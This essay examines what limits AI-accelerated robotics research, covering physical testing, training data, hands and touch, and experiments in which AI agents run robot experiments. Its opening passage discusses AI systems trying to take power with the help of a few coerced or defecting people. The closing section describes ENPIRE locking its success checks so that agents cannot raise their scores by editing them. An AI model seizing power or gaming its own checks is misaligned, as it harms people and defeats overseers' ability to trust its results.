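Cotra asked about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people with head cameras and earpieces do whatever physical work an AI population still needs. Lee agreed that an AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, if people were willing, which he hopes they wouldn't be. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people. He pointed out that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

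Cotra said she had in mind a thousand or a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots, doing only what the machines couldn't. Lee still disagreed, arguing that miners, loggers and the people who crawl under buildings to connect fibre-optic cables work all over the world, and that even if a machine does 99 percent of a job, somebody has to be there for the rest. If the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, for example, it needs a person at that mine. Lee wasn't sure how many people this would take, but he thought it might be millions or even hundreds of millions.

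Instruction weakens his argument a little, because one person with an earpiece could do several trades' work at the same site, though not at two sites at once. In an invented example, an economy with 10,000 essential sites, each with four rotating crews of five, would need 200,000 people. This suggests that having to staff separate sites could by itself push the number well past a few thousand without reaching tens of millions.

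They also disagreed about expertise. Lee asked how long the rest of humanity would take to restart the world's chip factories if everyone who worked in them disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it could be decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. An AI that lacked this knowledge couldn't pass it on to a novice either. Cotra answered that companies will have a profit motive to train AI on such work, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. While the experts are alive and cooperative, an AI could also ask them, so Lee's objection is strongest if they are gone.

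Cotra thinks the number of people an AI depends on matters because AI systems might try to take power. An AI that depends on a million people needs the cooperation of something like a society, while one that depends on a few hundred or a few thousand might manage with people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. She would like researchers to map every step of AI production and track how many people it requires. She guesses that it requires tens of millions today.

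## The case that physical experiments would set the pace

Sceptics argue first that some experiments would take just as long with more workers. A robotics test needs a machine that moves at its own speed, wears out and runs short of spare parts, and even a cleverer researcher has to wait for it.

### Where the feedback comes from

Inference Magazine warns against assuming that robot algorithms would improve as fast as algorithms for AI research. Automated researchers can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but they also need physical trials to test a better robot policy.

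Suppose a robot's old policy gets a plug into its socket 80 percent of the time, and an AI develops a new one that it predicts will succeed 85 percent of the time. Telling the two apart reliably takes about 900 attempts with each. At 20 seconds an attempt, including returning the plug to its starting position, the 1,800 attempts would take one robot arm about ten hours. That tests only one idea, and the new policy may turn out to be no better.

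Some checks take even longer. ARIA, a British research agency, is funding several attempts at an artificial skin, including one built on a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it. Inference Magazine expects very capable AI to be good at deciding where the sensors should go and how to wire them, but thinks a simulation would be an imperfect substitute for seeing whether the skin survives a month of hard use. It concludes that very good AI would cut the number of design-and-test rounds to a minimum, but not to zero, and that making prototypes would then limit the pace.

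Tom Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He argues that AI can't get good at most things without practice, and that practice comes only from slow interaction with the real world. Better sample efficiency, in his view, doesn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. He thinks simulation wouldn't help much either, because AI systems confined to a data centre couldn't tell whether they were improving at a skill or only at their own test of it. As evidence he cites SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, where the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept.

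Reed warns readers that he makes bombastic claims, often flippantly, and he isn't writing about robots specifically. Much of his argument is about tasks such as winning an election or pleasing a market, where success depends on preferences that people haven't revealed yet. That part doesn't carry over to robotics, since anyone can see whether a plug is in a socket. But someone still has to check the result on a real robot, because a policy can score well in a simulator by exploiting the simulator's errors, and its designers may find out only when a real arm fails.

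### Fast and slow work in a robotics laboratory

Praveen Selvaraj and Ville Kuosmanen, founders of the start-up Safe Robotics, examine robotics activity by activity in their June 2026 SoTA Letters essay, *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*. They borrow the futurist Ray Kurzweil's idea that a field moves fast when its work is digital and its products help make the next generation of products, both of which are true of AI research.

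In robotics, they count model training as fast, although only a few laboratories have the data and computing power for it. Hardware design is mostly slow but is speeding up, because AI coding tools can now write programs that describe parts. They count the rest of their list as slow. People have to record teleoperated demonstrations in real time, one after another. Reinforcement learning needs a fleet of physical robots, and they expect it to become the tightest constraint once the underlying models are good enough.

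Proponents of this view think people underrate maintenance most of all. A research robot has hundreds of moving parts, and any one of them can stop the whole machine. If 200 parts each worked 99.5 percent of the time and failed independently, the robot would work only 37 percent of the time. A replacement for a burnt-out motor may take two weeks to arrive. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen say that a team testing a new version of a policy on real robots waits days or weeks for a result, because someone has to run the robots and reset the scene after every attempt.

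The two founders have a commercial interest in this argument. Safe Robotics is building a fleet of robots on which other teams can test their policies, so it gains customers if those teams believe that physical testing is the bottleneck and that the bottleneck can be fixed. The essay offers no results yet for the company's plan to cut testing from days or weeks to hours. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), a university publication that doesn't sell robot testing, is less specific but compatible with the founders' argument. It says the speed of future advances depends on high-quality training data, simulated interaction and an understanding of the physical world.

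Selvaraj and Kuosmanen also claim that robotics has no feedback loop like the one in AI research. A better robot moves objects but doesn't design or train the next robot, just as an Airbus is no help in designing the next Airbus. They allow one small exception, which is the data a working fleet of robots collects.

This describes today's robots well, but it should become less true as robots improve. A robot that can reliably put the plug back on the table can reset another robot's experiment. *Import AI 463* (Clark, 2026) describes ENPIRE, in which AI coding agents improve robot policies on one robot or several at once, while software handles the resets and checks. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the current examples "suggestive at best". Robotics can also benefit from AI's feedback loop, since each better coding model speeds up the writing of robot software.

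A commenter on Inference Magazine's article expects a broader and slower feedback loop, in which research, robots, energy and factories help expand one another and people do less and less of the work. Robotics would accelerate, but construction would limit its initial pace, because people take years to build a factory or a power plant.

### How much faster the whole project would go

The common core of these arguments fits in one formula. Let p be the share of development time that is physical and that nobody can speed up. If AI makes everything else k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

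1 / (p + (1 − p)/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

If a ten-month project includes four months of physical work, p is 0.4. If AI did the other six months of thinking, coding and analysis 100 times faster, that part would take less than two days. The physical work would still take four months, so the whole project would go about 2.5 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would barely improve on that, because the speedup can't exceed 1/p, which is 2.5 here.

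The weak point is the phrase "nobody can speed up". A better researcher wastes fewer experiments. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about biology by the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this point in a footnote: AI could learn more from a first round of experiments, so that the second went straight to the important questions. If AI divides the number of physical trials by m, and all the physical time is trials, then p/m replaces the first p in the formula. With p still at 0.4, the results are:

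| Physical trials still needed | Other work 10 times faster | Other work 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2x | 2.5x |
| Half | 3.8x | 4.9x |
| A quarter | 6.3x | 9.4x |
| A tenth | 10x | 22x |

Halving the trials improves the total far more than raising k from 10 to 100. This reply therefore weakens the simple version of the sceptical case, in which a fixed p gives a fixed ceiling. The two sides then need to argue about how well an AI chooses experiments rather than how fast it thinks.

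The plug experiment could be designed better. Counting only successes and failures throws away most of the information. A researcher who recorded the force at every moment of contact, and started both policies from the same positions, could probably tell them apart in far fewer than 900 attempts each. An AI could also use a simulator to discard bad ideas before testing any on a physical arm.

Advanced AI could do much less to reduce the number of trials needed to prove that a policy is reliable. To show with 95 percent confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team that relies on trials alone needs about 3,000 successes in a row, however skilled the team is. It could use fewer only if it had other good evidence about how the policy fails.

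The 0.4 in the formula is an illustration, not a measurement, and p will differ widely between training a new policy for an existing arm and developing a new hand. The formula also assumes that each task starts only when the previous one is finished. Real teams write code while they wait for parts, so the gain from faster thinking may be smaller than the formula implies. If half of the desk work already happens during physical waits, speeding up that half saves no time.

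### Trials can run side by side, but many waits can't

Agentic's *When Bits Hit Atoms* states the sceptical view most starkly. It argues that more chips don't make physical processes run faster, that physical systems can't be reset with a command, and that any step requiring contact with the real world becomes the bottleneck. The obvious reply is to buy more robots. Three thousand plug insertions take almost 17 hours on one arm and about ten minutes on a hundred. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* makes this reply more generally, noting that robots learn dexterity mostly from interactions that last a second or two, such as a grasp, so a fleet of arms or a simulator could run vast numbers of them.

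Running trials in parallel saves time when the work can be split among many machines, but it doesn't shorten a process that has to run its course, such as delivery or wear. Ordering ten motors doesn't make the first one arrive sooner. A thousand motors that run for an hour each add up to a thousand hours of use, but none of them has run for more than an hour, so the test can't show what wears out in the second month.

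Suppose the four physical months in the earlier example consist of three months of trials and one month of waiting for a motor and an endurance test. AI cuts the number of trials to a quarter and spreads them over ten arms, which reduces the three months to about two days. The desk work takes another two days. The month of waiting does not get shorter, so the project takes about five weeks, almost nine times faster than before. Adding a thousand more arms would save only about two days.

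Money and planning can shorten some waits. A team can order parts before it is sure it needs them. It can also make twenty versions of a robot finger at once and learn from all of them, which may replace several rounds of making one and correcting it. This works only if the AI can guess beforehand which versions are worth making, but failed prototypes are often most useful for revealing problems nobody had thought of.

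### When safety limits the size of the fleet

Even trials that could run in parallel may have to wait until someone knows they are safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, use self-driving cars to make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare the cars with the game-playing program AlphaZero. In both cases, a better system produces better data, which is then used to improve the system again. This process took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for self-driving cars, because safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the last.

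The mileage since then fits the argument. Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles with no human driver at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had more than 270 million such miles to analyse, and counted 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The company has an interest in that comparison, but only the mileage matters here. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo gives for its fleet, the first million would now take less than two days. The fleet could always have learned in parallel in principle, but Waymo first had to establish that this wouldn't kill people.

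*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* instead attributes Waymo's slow expansion to the need to map each new city and build software for it, and argues that a system with human-level intelligence could skip that work. This is plausible for the spread from city to city, but Waymo would still need evidence that the system was safe. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before its record alone showed, with 95 percent confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, that would take almost a year and a half. Lesser injuries are more common, so they would give an earlier indication. A new human driver can get a licence after a test lasting less than an hour, but only because examiners have long experience of how people who pass it go on to drive.

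Whether the analogy applies depends on where the robot works. Narayanan and Kapoor limit it to tasks that are hard to simulate and in which errors have serious consequences. That includes a home robot that lifts an elderly person out of bed, but not an arm that pushes plugs into sockets behind a fence. The arm's owner can run a thousand trials in a night if she can afford the plugs.

They also describe a barrier unrelated to safety. The learning loop may have to run separately in each industry, or even in each firm, because much know-how is unwritten and firms guard their data. A fleet of robots spread over a thousand factories would then learn less than its size suggests.

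### Counting the rounds

Amodei accepts that the speed of the outside world limits progress, but he still expects progress to be very rapid. He proposes asking how much each field would benefit from more intelligence. Some research would gain little from it, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. The limits he lists include data, human permission and the speed of the outside world, and he gives hardware and materials science as examples of the last. He expects these limits to constrain progress tightly at first, then less as intelligence is used to get around them.

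Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. Experiments and hardware design take time, and researchers have to repeat them a minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce, although much of the work could run in parallel. Amodei's company sells the kind of AI whose effects he is estimating, which is a reason to discount his optimism. It also makes the limit he describes more credible, because he had an incentive to leave it out.

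The tenfold figure may not transfer to robots. Amodei bases it partly on the observation that many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology are independent, so laboratories can pursue them at the same time. ARIA can likewise fund three kinds of touch sensor at once. But in a finished hand, one of those sensors has to work with the actuators, the wiring and the policy. Engineers get that right by building a hand, finding its faults and building another.

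In the LessWrong discussion of *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter doubts that anyone can be confident these limits have no workarounds. Some do have them. For example, engineers shorten endurance tests by running a part hotter or under a heavier load than it will meet in use, though they still need a slow test to confirm that the part fails in the same way under normal conditions. Sceptics can be right even if some delays are avoidable, as long as enough remain to set the pace.

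The minimum development time is then the number of rounds that must be done in sequence, multiplied by the length of each. As an invented example, a new gripping policy that needs 40 half-day rounds would take 20 days, while a new hand that needs eight six-week rounds would take 48 weeks. An AI that halved the number of rounds for the hand would still need 24 weeks. A team that builds hands could therefore find the same AI merely helpful, even if progress seemed explosive to a team that trains policies.

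Selvaraj and Kuosmanen give some durations, but neither they nor Amodei count the rounds in a robotics project. A laboratory could use its own records to count the redesigns that had to wait for the previous one's result, and to note how long each wait lasted. If it then ran a comparable project with AI choosing the experiments, comparing the number and length of the waits would show how much of the physical time was unavoidable.

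## Whether algorithms, data or hardware hold robots back

Roboticists disagree about what robots lack, and how long a robotics project spends on physical work depends on the answer. Some blame a shortage of training data, others fragile hands with almost no sense of touch, and others algorithms that learn too little from the data they get.

### A hundred thousand years of data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known argument about data in a *Science Robotics* editorial and expands on it in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the data used to train a large vision-language model. A robot needs video paired with motor commands, and the largest such dataset he knew of held about one year of data, which many people and robots had recorded in less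 than a year. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot with a ChatGPT-sized dataset will arrive in 100,000 years.

The first number is reasonable as a rough estimate. Someone reading 250 words a minute without ever sleeping would read about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three words to every four tokens, 13 trillion words is between 17 and 18 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a large model. Someone reading eight hours a day would need three times as long. Goldberg's page includes images in the total, whereas in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) he describes counting only text. The estimate is too rough for this difference to matter much.

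The estimated waiting time is much less solid, because it assumes that nobody hires more operators. Goldberg points out that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, so operators who each recorded 2,000 hours a year would need 438,000 working years. At $20 an hour, their wages would cost about $17.5 billion, excluding the robots. The project would be enormous, but 438,000 people could finish it in a year. If operators instead recorded one year of data in the first year, as Goldberg assumes, and doubled the amount each year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the seventeenth year.

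The comparison also assumes that an hour of robot data teaches as much as an hour of reading, and that robots need as many hours as language models do. Goldberg expects robots to need more, but this is a guess because nobody has trained one on anything close to that many hours of data.

Goldberg says that Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that have sorted more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year dataset, yet it hasn't produced a general-purpose robot, because the machines handle only packages. Robots lack variety in their data at least as much as volume, which suggests that years are the wrong unit for measuring it. Goldberg proposes getting robots into paid work by combining learned models with conventional engineering, then having them collect data on the job and move on to related tasks. Ambi's business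 follows this approach, so he has a stake in the diagnosis.

### Substitutes for robot data

Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, and simulators can produce as much data as the available chips allow. He doesn't trust either source for teaching robots to work with their hands, because software can't yet recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional video, and simulators get friction and contact slightly wrong.

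Sergey Levine's *Sporks of AGI* gives a more general reason for doubt. Levine, another Berkeley roboticist, co-founded Physical Intelligence, a company that builds VLAs. A spork combines a spoon and a fork but does neither job well, and he applies the name to simulation, videos of people, and recordings from handheld grippers.

Levine argues that a substitute for robot data helps only where the model treats it like the real thing. Suppose a team trains a policy to insert plugs using videos of human hands. A weak model may hardly distinguish a hand from a gripper, so what it learns from one carries over to the other. A stronger model can distinguish them and can learn two separate skills. The team could hide the difference by painting out the hands, but then the video no longer shows how the fingers hold the plug. As models improve, therefore, either less carries over from substitutes or the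 team must remove more information from them. Levine concludes that substitutes can supplement robot data but can't replace it.

Readers of the essay raised good objections. One called it a tautology that the best thing to train on is the thing itself, and said the useful question is how much of the real thing a robot needs, since tennis players build most of their skill in drills. Another noted that a robot hand with fingers resembles a human hand more than it does a two-finger gripper. Video of people might therefore be a better source of training data for such a hand than data from other robots.

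Some evidence also suggests that substitutes for robot demonstrations work. *Imitation Learning with Precisely Labeled Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes policies that learned only from people using hand-held grippers and reached, on average, 88.1 percent of the performance of policies that learned from robot demonstrations. But the test took place in simulation, which leaves out any kind of slipping that the simulator's designers didn't foresee.

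*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), which Levine co-authored, complicates his argument further. The team tested robots in four kinds of situation that appeared only in videos of people. Adding the videos helped only once the model had already trained on sufficiently diverse robot data. If stronger models simply became better at telling hands from grippers, the videos should have helped them less.

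In Patel's 2025 interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine gives an explanation that fits this result. He says that a model trained on plenty of real data becomes much better at learning from other kinds of data, just as language models could learn from synthetic text only after training on a great deal of human writing. The case against substitutes is therefore strongest when a model trains on them first. Once a model has a broad base of robot data, an hour of human video may teach it a good deal, which would shrink the 100,000-year gap.

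### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades at MIT and at several companies, thinks most humanoid developers are collecting the wrong data. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that learning from huge datasets succeeded in speech, images and text partly because engineers had already worked out how to prepare the input. Speech software, for example, divides sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep voices intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Figure and Tesla plan to train their humanoids on video of people doing tasks, but Brooks thinks video leaves out most of what makes hands dexterous.

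His argument from history is weaker than his point about touch data, because later image networks dropped much of the built-in structure and learned it from more data. The lack of touch data is a serious problem, as it is for Davidson's plan to film people at work.

As evidence, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, can't pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. She still has feeling in the rest of her hand and can sense the force in her muscles, which most robots can't match. She does light the match, with her eyes and years of practice making up for part of the lost touch.

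Johansson's work is also the source of a number that many articles about robot hands repeat. In 1979 he estimated that the hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Inference Magazine compares this with robot hands that have 17 and 94 tactile sensors, figures it takes from the newsletter Construction Physics.

That comparison is now out of date, at least for the best hands. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes the Sharpa Wave, a human-sized hand with 22 independent movements and more than 1,000 tactile sensors in each fingertip. It can detect a force of 0.005 newtons, about the weight of half a gram. These figures are product specifications rather than independent test results, and the article also reports the maker's reservations about general-purpose dexterity. Sensor counts also leave out differences in type.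 Human skin has four types of touch receptor, which respond to steady or changing pressure over small or large patches of skin. A new sensor also has no training data at first, because older recordings don't contain its readings.

Strength is harder to compare. According to Construction Physics, an average man can lift at least 20 kilograms in each hand, against 9 kilograms for NASA's Robonaut 2 and 4 for the Shadow hand, but both robot hands are older designs. Four kilograms is enough for most things on a kitchen table. Binder notes that industrial arms have surpassed human arms in force and precision for more than half a century. The difficulty is fitting that strength into something as small as a finger.

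Durability may be the most serious hardware problem. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work, which is why factories still use suction cups and two parallel jaws. Jang (2021), then a robotics researcher at Google, wrote that five-fingered hands managed only a few hundred trials before they began to wear down or break. A worker who handles one object every ten seconds gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so a hand like that would begin to fail in the first half of the shift. Hands have improved since 2021, but the number of sensors in a hand doesn't measure how much.

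Levine sees hardware as a smaller problem, telling Patel that today's AI systems "are not pushing the hardware to the limit". He bought robot arms for $30,000 each when he started his laboratory, and says his company now pays about $3,000. Part of the saving comes from software, because a robot that corrects itself by watching its own hand doesn't need such precise joints. Brooks and Levine both have commercial interests in the question, as Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid firms for investment, and Levine's makes robot software.

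### What people do with less practice

People who blame the algorithms point to how little practice a person needs. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says operators typically repeat a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times to train a policy by imitation. Three hundred repetitions of 20 seconds take 100 minutes. That isn't long for one task, but the team has to record new demonstrations for the next one, whereas a person who can fold towels needs only a quick look to fold a pillowcase.

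Holson has also proposed fifteen challenges for humanoids that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out. A child who is awake for 13 hours a day has about 38,000 hours of experience by age eight, equivalent to a little over four years of round-the-clock experience. Goldberg's target is more than 20,000 times that amount.

Evolution accounts for part of that ratio, but even an algorithm that learned a hundred times less efficiently than a child would need only about 430 years of data, which 1,900 operators could record in a year. If researchers found the kind of algorithm Davidson expects, and the data covered enough different situations, the data shortage Goldberg describes would mostly disappear.

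Other weaknesses of current policies also look algorithmic. Patel described the models at Levine's company as having about two billion parameters, a response time of a tenth of a second and about one second of context. A policy with one second of memory can't remember that it has already tried the plug slightly to the left. Levine thinks dexterity should come before memory, since a well-practised movement needs little memory. He doesn't know whether the brain's advantage comes from better algorithms or better hardware.

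He does think a model learns faster once it has some skill. While developing the VLA π0.5, his team found that once the model was good enough, they could improve it by telling the robot what to do next, such as putting the cup in the sink. Each instruction takes seconds, and nobody has to move the robot's arms.

### Letting a person pilot the robot

One test that can separate some of these explanations is to have a skilled person pilot the robot through the same task the policy attempts, such as putting a plug into a socket, using the same cameras and sensors. If the pilot succeeds where the policy fails, the robot's body is good enough and the problem is its control. If the pilot fails too, the body or its sensing may be the problem.

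Researchers run part of this test whenever they record demonstrations, because a pilot has to do a task on the robot before a policy can imitate it. Every robot that learned to fold laundry or assemble boxes from teleoperation has a body that can do that task. Stanford's PR1 prototype also tidied a living room under remote control in 2008. But a video of a success doesn't show how often the pilot failed, and It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* puts the success rate that most real jobs require at 97 to 99.9 percent or higher. A pilot would have to reach that rate to show that the body is good enough for paid work.

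ALOHA, a set of low-cost two-fingered arms that a Stanford-led team introduced in 2023, gives a clearer comparison. Its operators threaded a Velcro cable tie through the tie's own small loop many times to record demonstrations, so the arms were clearly capable of the task. The policy that learned from those demonstrations succeeded in only about one attempt in five, although the team's policies managed some other tasks, such as slotting in a battery, more than 80 percent of the time. But the operators stood next to the arms and watched them directly, while the policy had to find a thin black strip in camera images, so some of the difference may have come from sensing. A fair test would have made the operators use the camera images too.

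Pilots have limits too. According to Holson, they get no good force information from the robot's wrists, can't feel what its fingers touch, and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. He estimates from videos that they work to within 1 to 3 centimetres. That is precise enough for folding towels and T-shirts, which may be one reason robots fold so many of them.

A person piloting a robot can sometimes work without a sense of touch. For years surgeons stitched tissue through robotic instruments that gave them little or no sense of force, judging the tension by eye. Binder gives the example of the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers and which amputees use to farm and weld. He says the hook has no sense of touch, though users feel some of the pull through the cable and harness. Both examples involve people with long training, and neither shows that the work is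 as quick or easy as with a bare hand.

When a pilot fails, researchers can narrow down the cause by taking the gripper off the robot and putting it in the person's hand. RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, notes that hand-held devices allow quick movements and precise force feedback. The results would then point to different parts of the system:

| Person holding the gripper | Person piloting the robot | Policy on the same robot | Likely limit |
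|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The algorithm or its training data |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The arm, the cameras or the pilot's connection to them |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The gripper |

Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that makes a similar check possible for hands with fingers. The user wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres away, moves the robot's fingers with their own, and feels the forces at the joints. If a practised user of the glove couldn't change a light bulb, a better policy for the same hand probably wouldn't help much. Counting the tasks that people can and can't do with the Sharpa Wave would be more informative than counting its sensors.

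### What piloting misses

A pilot's success is much stronger evidence about what a robot's hardware can do than a pilot's failure. A pilot may fail because it is hard to steer 22 finger movements through a glove, even if the hand is capable of the task. A policy could use all of those movements at once and read a thousand sensors in each fingertip, none of which the pilot can feel. Similarly, the numbed woman's trouble with the match didn't show what her hand could do once the anaesthetic wore off.

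A slow test can make a robot's body look worse than it is. If a pilot operating the robot remotely takes four minutes to do a job that a worker does in one, the robot can do the job but may not be worth buying. The delay could come from the pilot's caution, the connection or slow actuators, and only the actuators are a fault in the body. An afternoon's test also doesn't measure durability, since a pilot can thread twenty cable ties perfectly with a hand that will break next week.

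The test also doesn't distinguish a bad algorithm from a lack of data. To do that, researchers have to change one while holding the other fixed, for example by training two algorithms on the same recordings, or one algorithm on twice as many. If success rises steadily with more varied recordings, the team should collect more. If success levels off well below what the pilots achieved, the algorithm or the sensing needs improvement.

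### What the diagnosis means for automated research

AI researchers would help most if algorithms are the main limit. They could try thousands of learning methods on existing recordings and test only the best few on real robot arms, so little of the work would be physical.

If robots mainly lack data, AI could still reduce the hours of recorded data they need and choose which situations to record. Many people could record at once, so extra money would save a lot of time.

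AI would help least with a shortage of good robot hands, because people would still have to build each new design and test how well it withstands wear. Better hands would also need new demonstrations, because recordings made with the old hands would lack the data from the new sensors.

Which limit comes first probably depends on the job. Pilots have already shown that two-finger grippers can do much of the work of folding, sorting and clearing tables, so better control could bring large gains there with machines that companies can already buy. Better control alone is less likely to be enough for jobs that people do mostly by feel. Another article in The Robot Report points out that people can handle many objects in the dark or blindfolded, where cameras are no help. Inference Magazine likewise expects that perfect software on current hardware would make some valuable work possible but fall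 well short of everything people can do. A forecast that automated research will soon "solve robotics" is therefore much more plausible for clearing tables than for wiring electrical sockets.

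## What AI agents have achieved in robotics research

If algorithms are a large part of what limits robots, AI should already be useful to robotics researchers. In 2023 a language model could write one part of the training program for a simulated robot. By mid-2026 coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs over many steps, were running their own experiments on real robot arms.

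### Simulated hands and legs

Eureka, a system that Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, automated reward design, one of the harder parts of reinforcement learning. A language model wrote a reward function as computer code, a simulated robot trained on it, and the model revised the code after reading the training statistics. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *ENPIRE* that the simulator ran thousands of attempts a minute, so testing a bad reward wasted almost no time. Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) report in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* that Eureka's rewards matched or beat human-designed ones for walking and handling objects.

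Khandelwal and Gupta handed Claude much more of the work. They had it train a simulated four-legged robot to walk over rough ground at a commanded speed, and gave it only brief directions, such as to tune two different training methods or to look at a published example. Over more than 70 experiments, Claude read the logs, formed hypotheses, edited the rewards or the terrain, started training runs on four graphics processors and stopped runs that had frozen.

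The freezing was the hardest problem. Claude tried different starting positions, memory settings and numbers of simulated robots. Using fewer robots delayed the freezes but did not prevent them. Claude then varied the terrain and found that runs froze on ground with boxes and stair-like shapes but could finish on smoother ground. This approach was sensible, but it avoided the fault instead of repairing it, and some later runs still froze.

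Claude gave up on one training method, which had produced a robot that avoided falling by standing still. The average reward rose from about 7 to 116, but that comparison means little because Claude kept changing the reward formula and the terrain. The error in the robot's speed is a better measure. It fell from 0.29 in the eighth round of experiments to 0.263 in the twelfth, and two more rounds brought no improvement. Claude found a good configuration with little supervision, then spent several rounds making small gains.

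### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment with real hardware. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them a roboticist, into two teams of four and gave each team a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team finished seven of the eight tasks, while the other finished six, and it took about half as long on the tasks that both finished. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously.

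Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the dog's camera and laser scanner. The team without Claude believed a false claim it had read online, discarded the easiest way to connect, and eventually needed a hint from the organisers.

At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck on the connection too. In June 2026, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported a second phase in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked by itself. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task.

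| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 min 35 s |
| Those four and one more | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was therefore about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without it. Anthropic hadn't specifically tried to improve its models at robotics between the two tests.

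But the dog hardly had to move for these tasks. They consisted mostly of finding the right software library, opening a stream of data and writing a program to read it, so almost no physical work limited the speed-up. The human teams were also learning to use an unfamiliar machine, and someone who had set up the same model before would presumably have been much faster. Ilie and colleagues point out that no task required training a policy for low-level movement.

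Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the robot dog to fetch the ball. It could move the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People using the manufacturer's controller could do this after some practice, because they saw how their last command had made the ball drift and corrected the next one. A more experienced researcher at Anthropic also programmed the dog to fetch the ball autonomously, so the hardware was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current models would very likely succeed with more time and better supporting software, but they haven't demonstrated this.

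### How ENPIRE runs experiments on real arms

Researchers at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley built ENPIRE, which goes further than Project Fetch because its agents train policies. Its laboratory has eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, three or four cameras, a computer and its own coding agent.

In the first stage, people help the agents build an environment where experiments can run unattended. For each task, a person records a few minutes of successes and failures and specifies how accurate and fast the success check must be. An agent then writes the check, a program that distinguishes successes from failures. The check for inserting a pin combines the camera's view of the alignment, the gripper's height and an estimate of the force. The check for a zip tie uses two camera views, because a strap can look threaded from one view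 when it isn't.

The agent also writes a program that resets the scene. On tasks that depend on contact, the reset can return the arm to its position just before the hardest step, such as holding a pin over its hole, so that the robot spends its time on the part it gets wrong. Limits on the arms' movement and the grippers' force ensure that a bad attempt ends in a harmless stall. After people have assessed these programs, neither people nor agents change them for the rest of the experiment. This prevents an agent from raising its score by editing its own success check instead of improving the robot.

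People are less involved in the second stage. An agent receives the goal, reads published research, edits the training code, tries the new policy on its robot, studies the recordings and decides what to change. It can use imitation, reinforcement learning, hand-written rules or a mixture. When agents at several stations work on the same task, each tests its own ideas and copies the best ones from the others through a shared code repository.

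In one run on pin insertion, the agents tried more than 70 ideas, and a few of them produced most of the improvement. The best was to keep the policy close to recorded demonstrations during reinforcement learning, which added 10.8 percentage points to the success rate. Correcting an error in the arm's controller added 1.3 points, and changing the amount of data in each training step added 0.9. These are standard techniques that an experienced engineer would probably have tried too, though perhaps not in a single night. The agents reached a perfect score on this task sooner than a leading method in which people help with the training.

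### What 99 percent means

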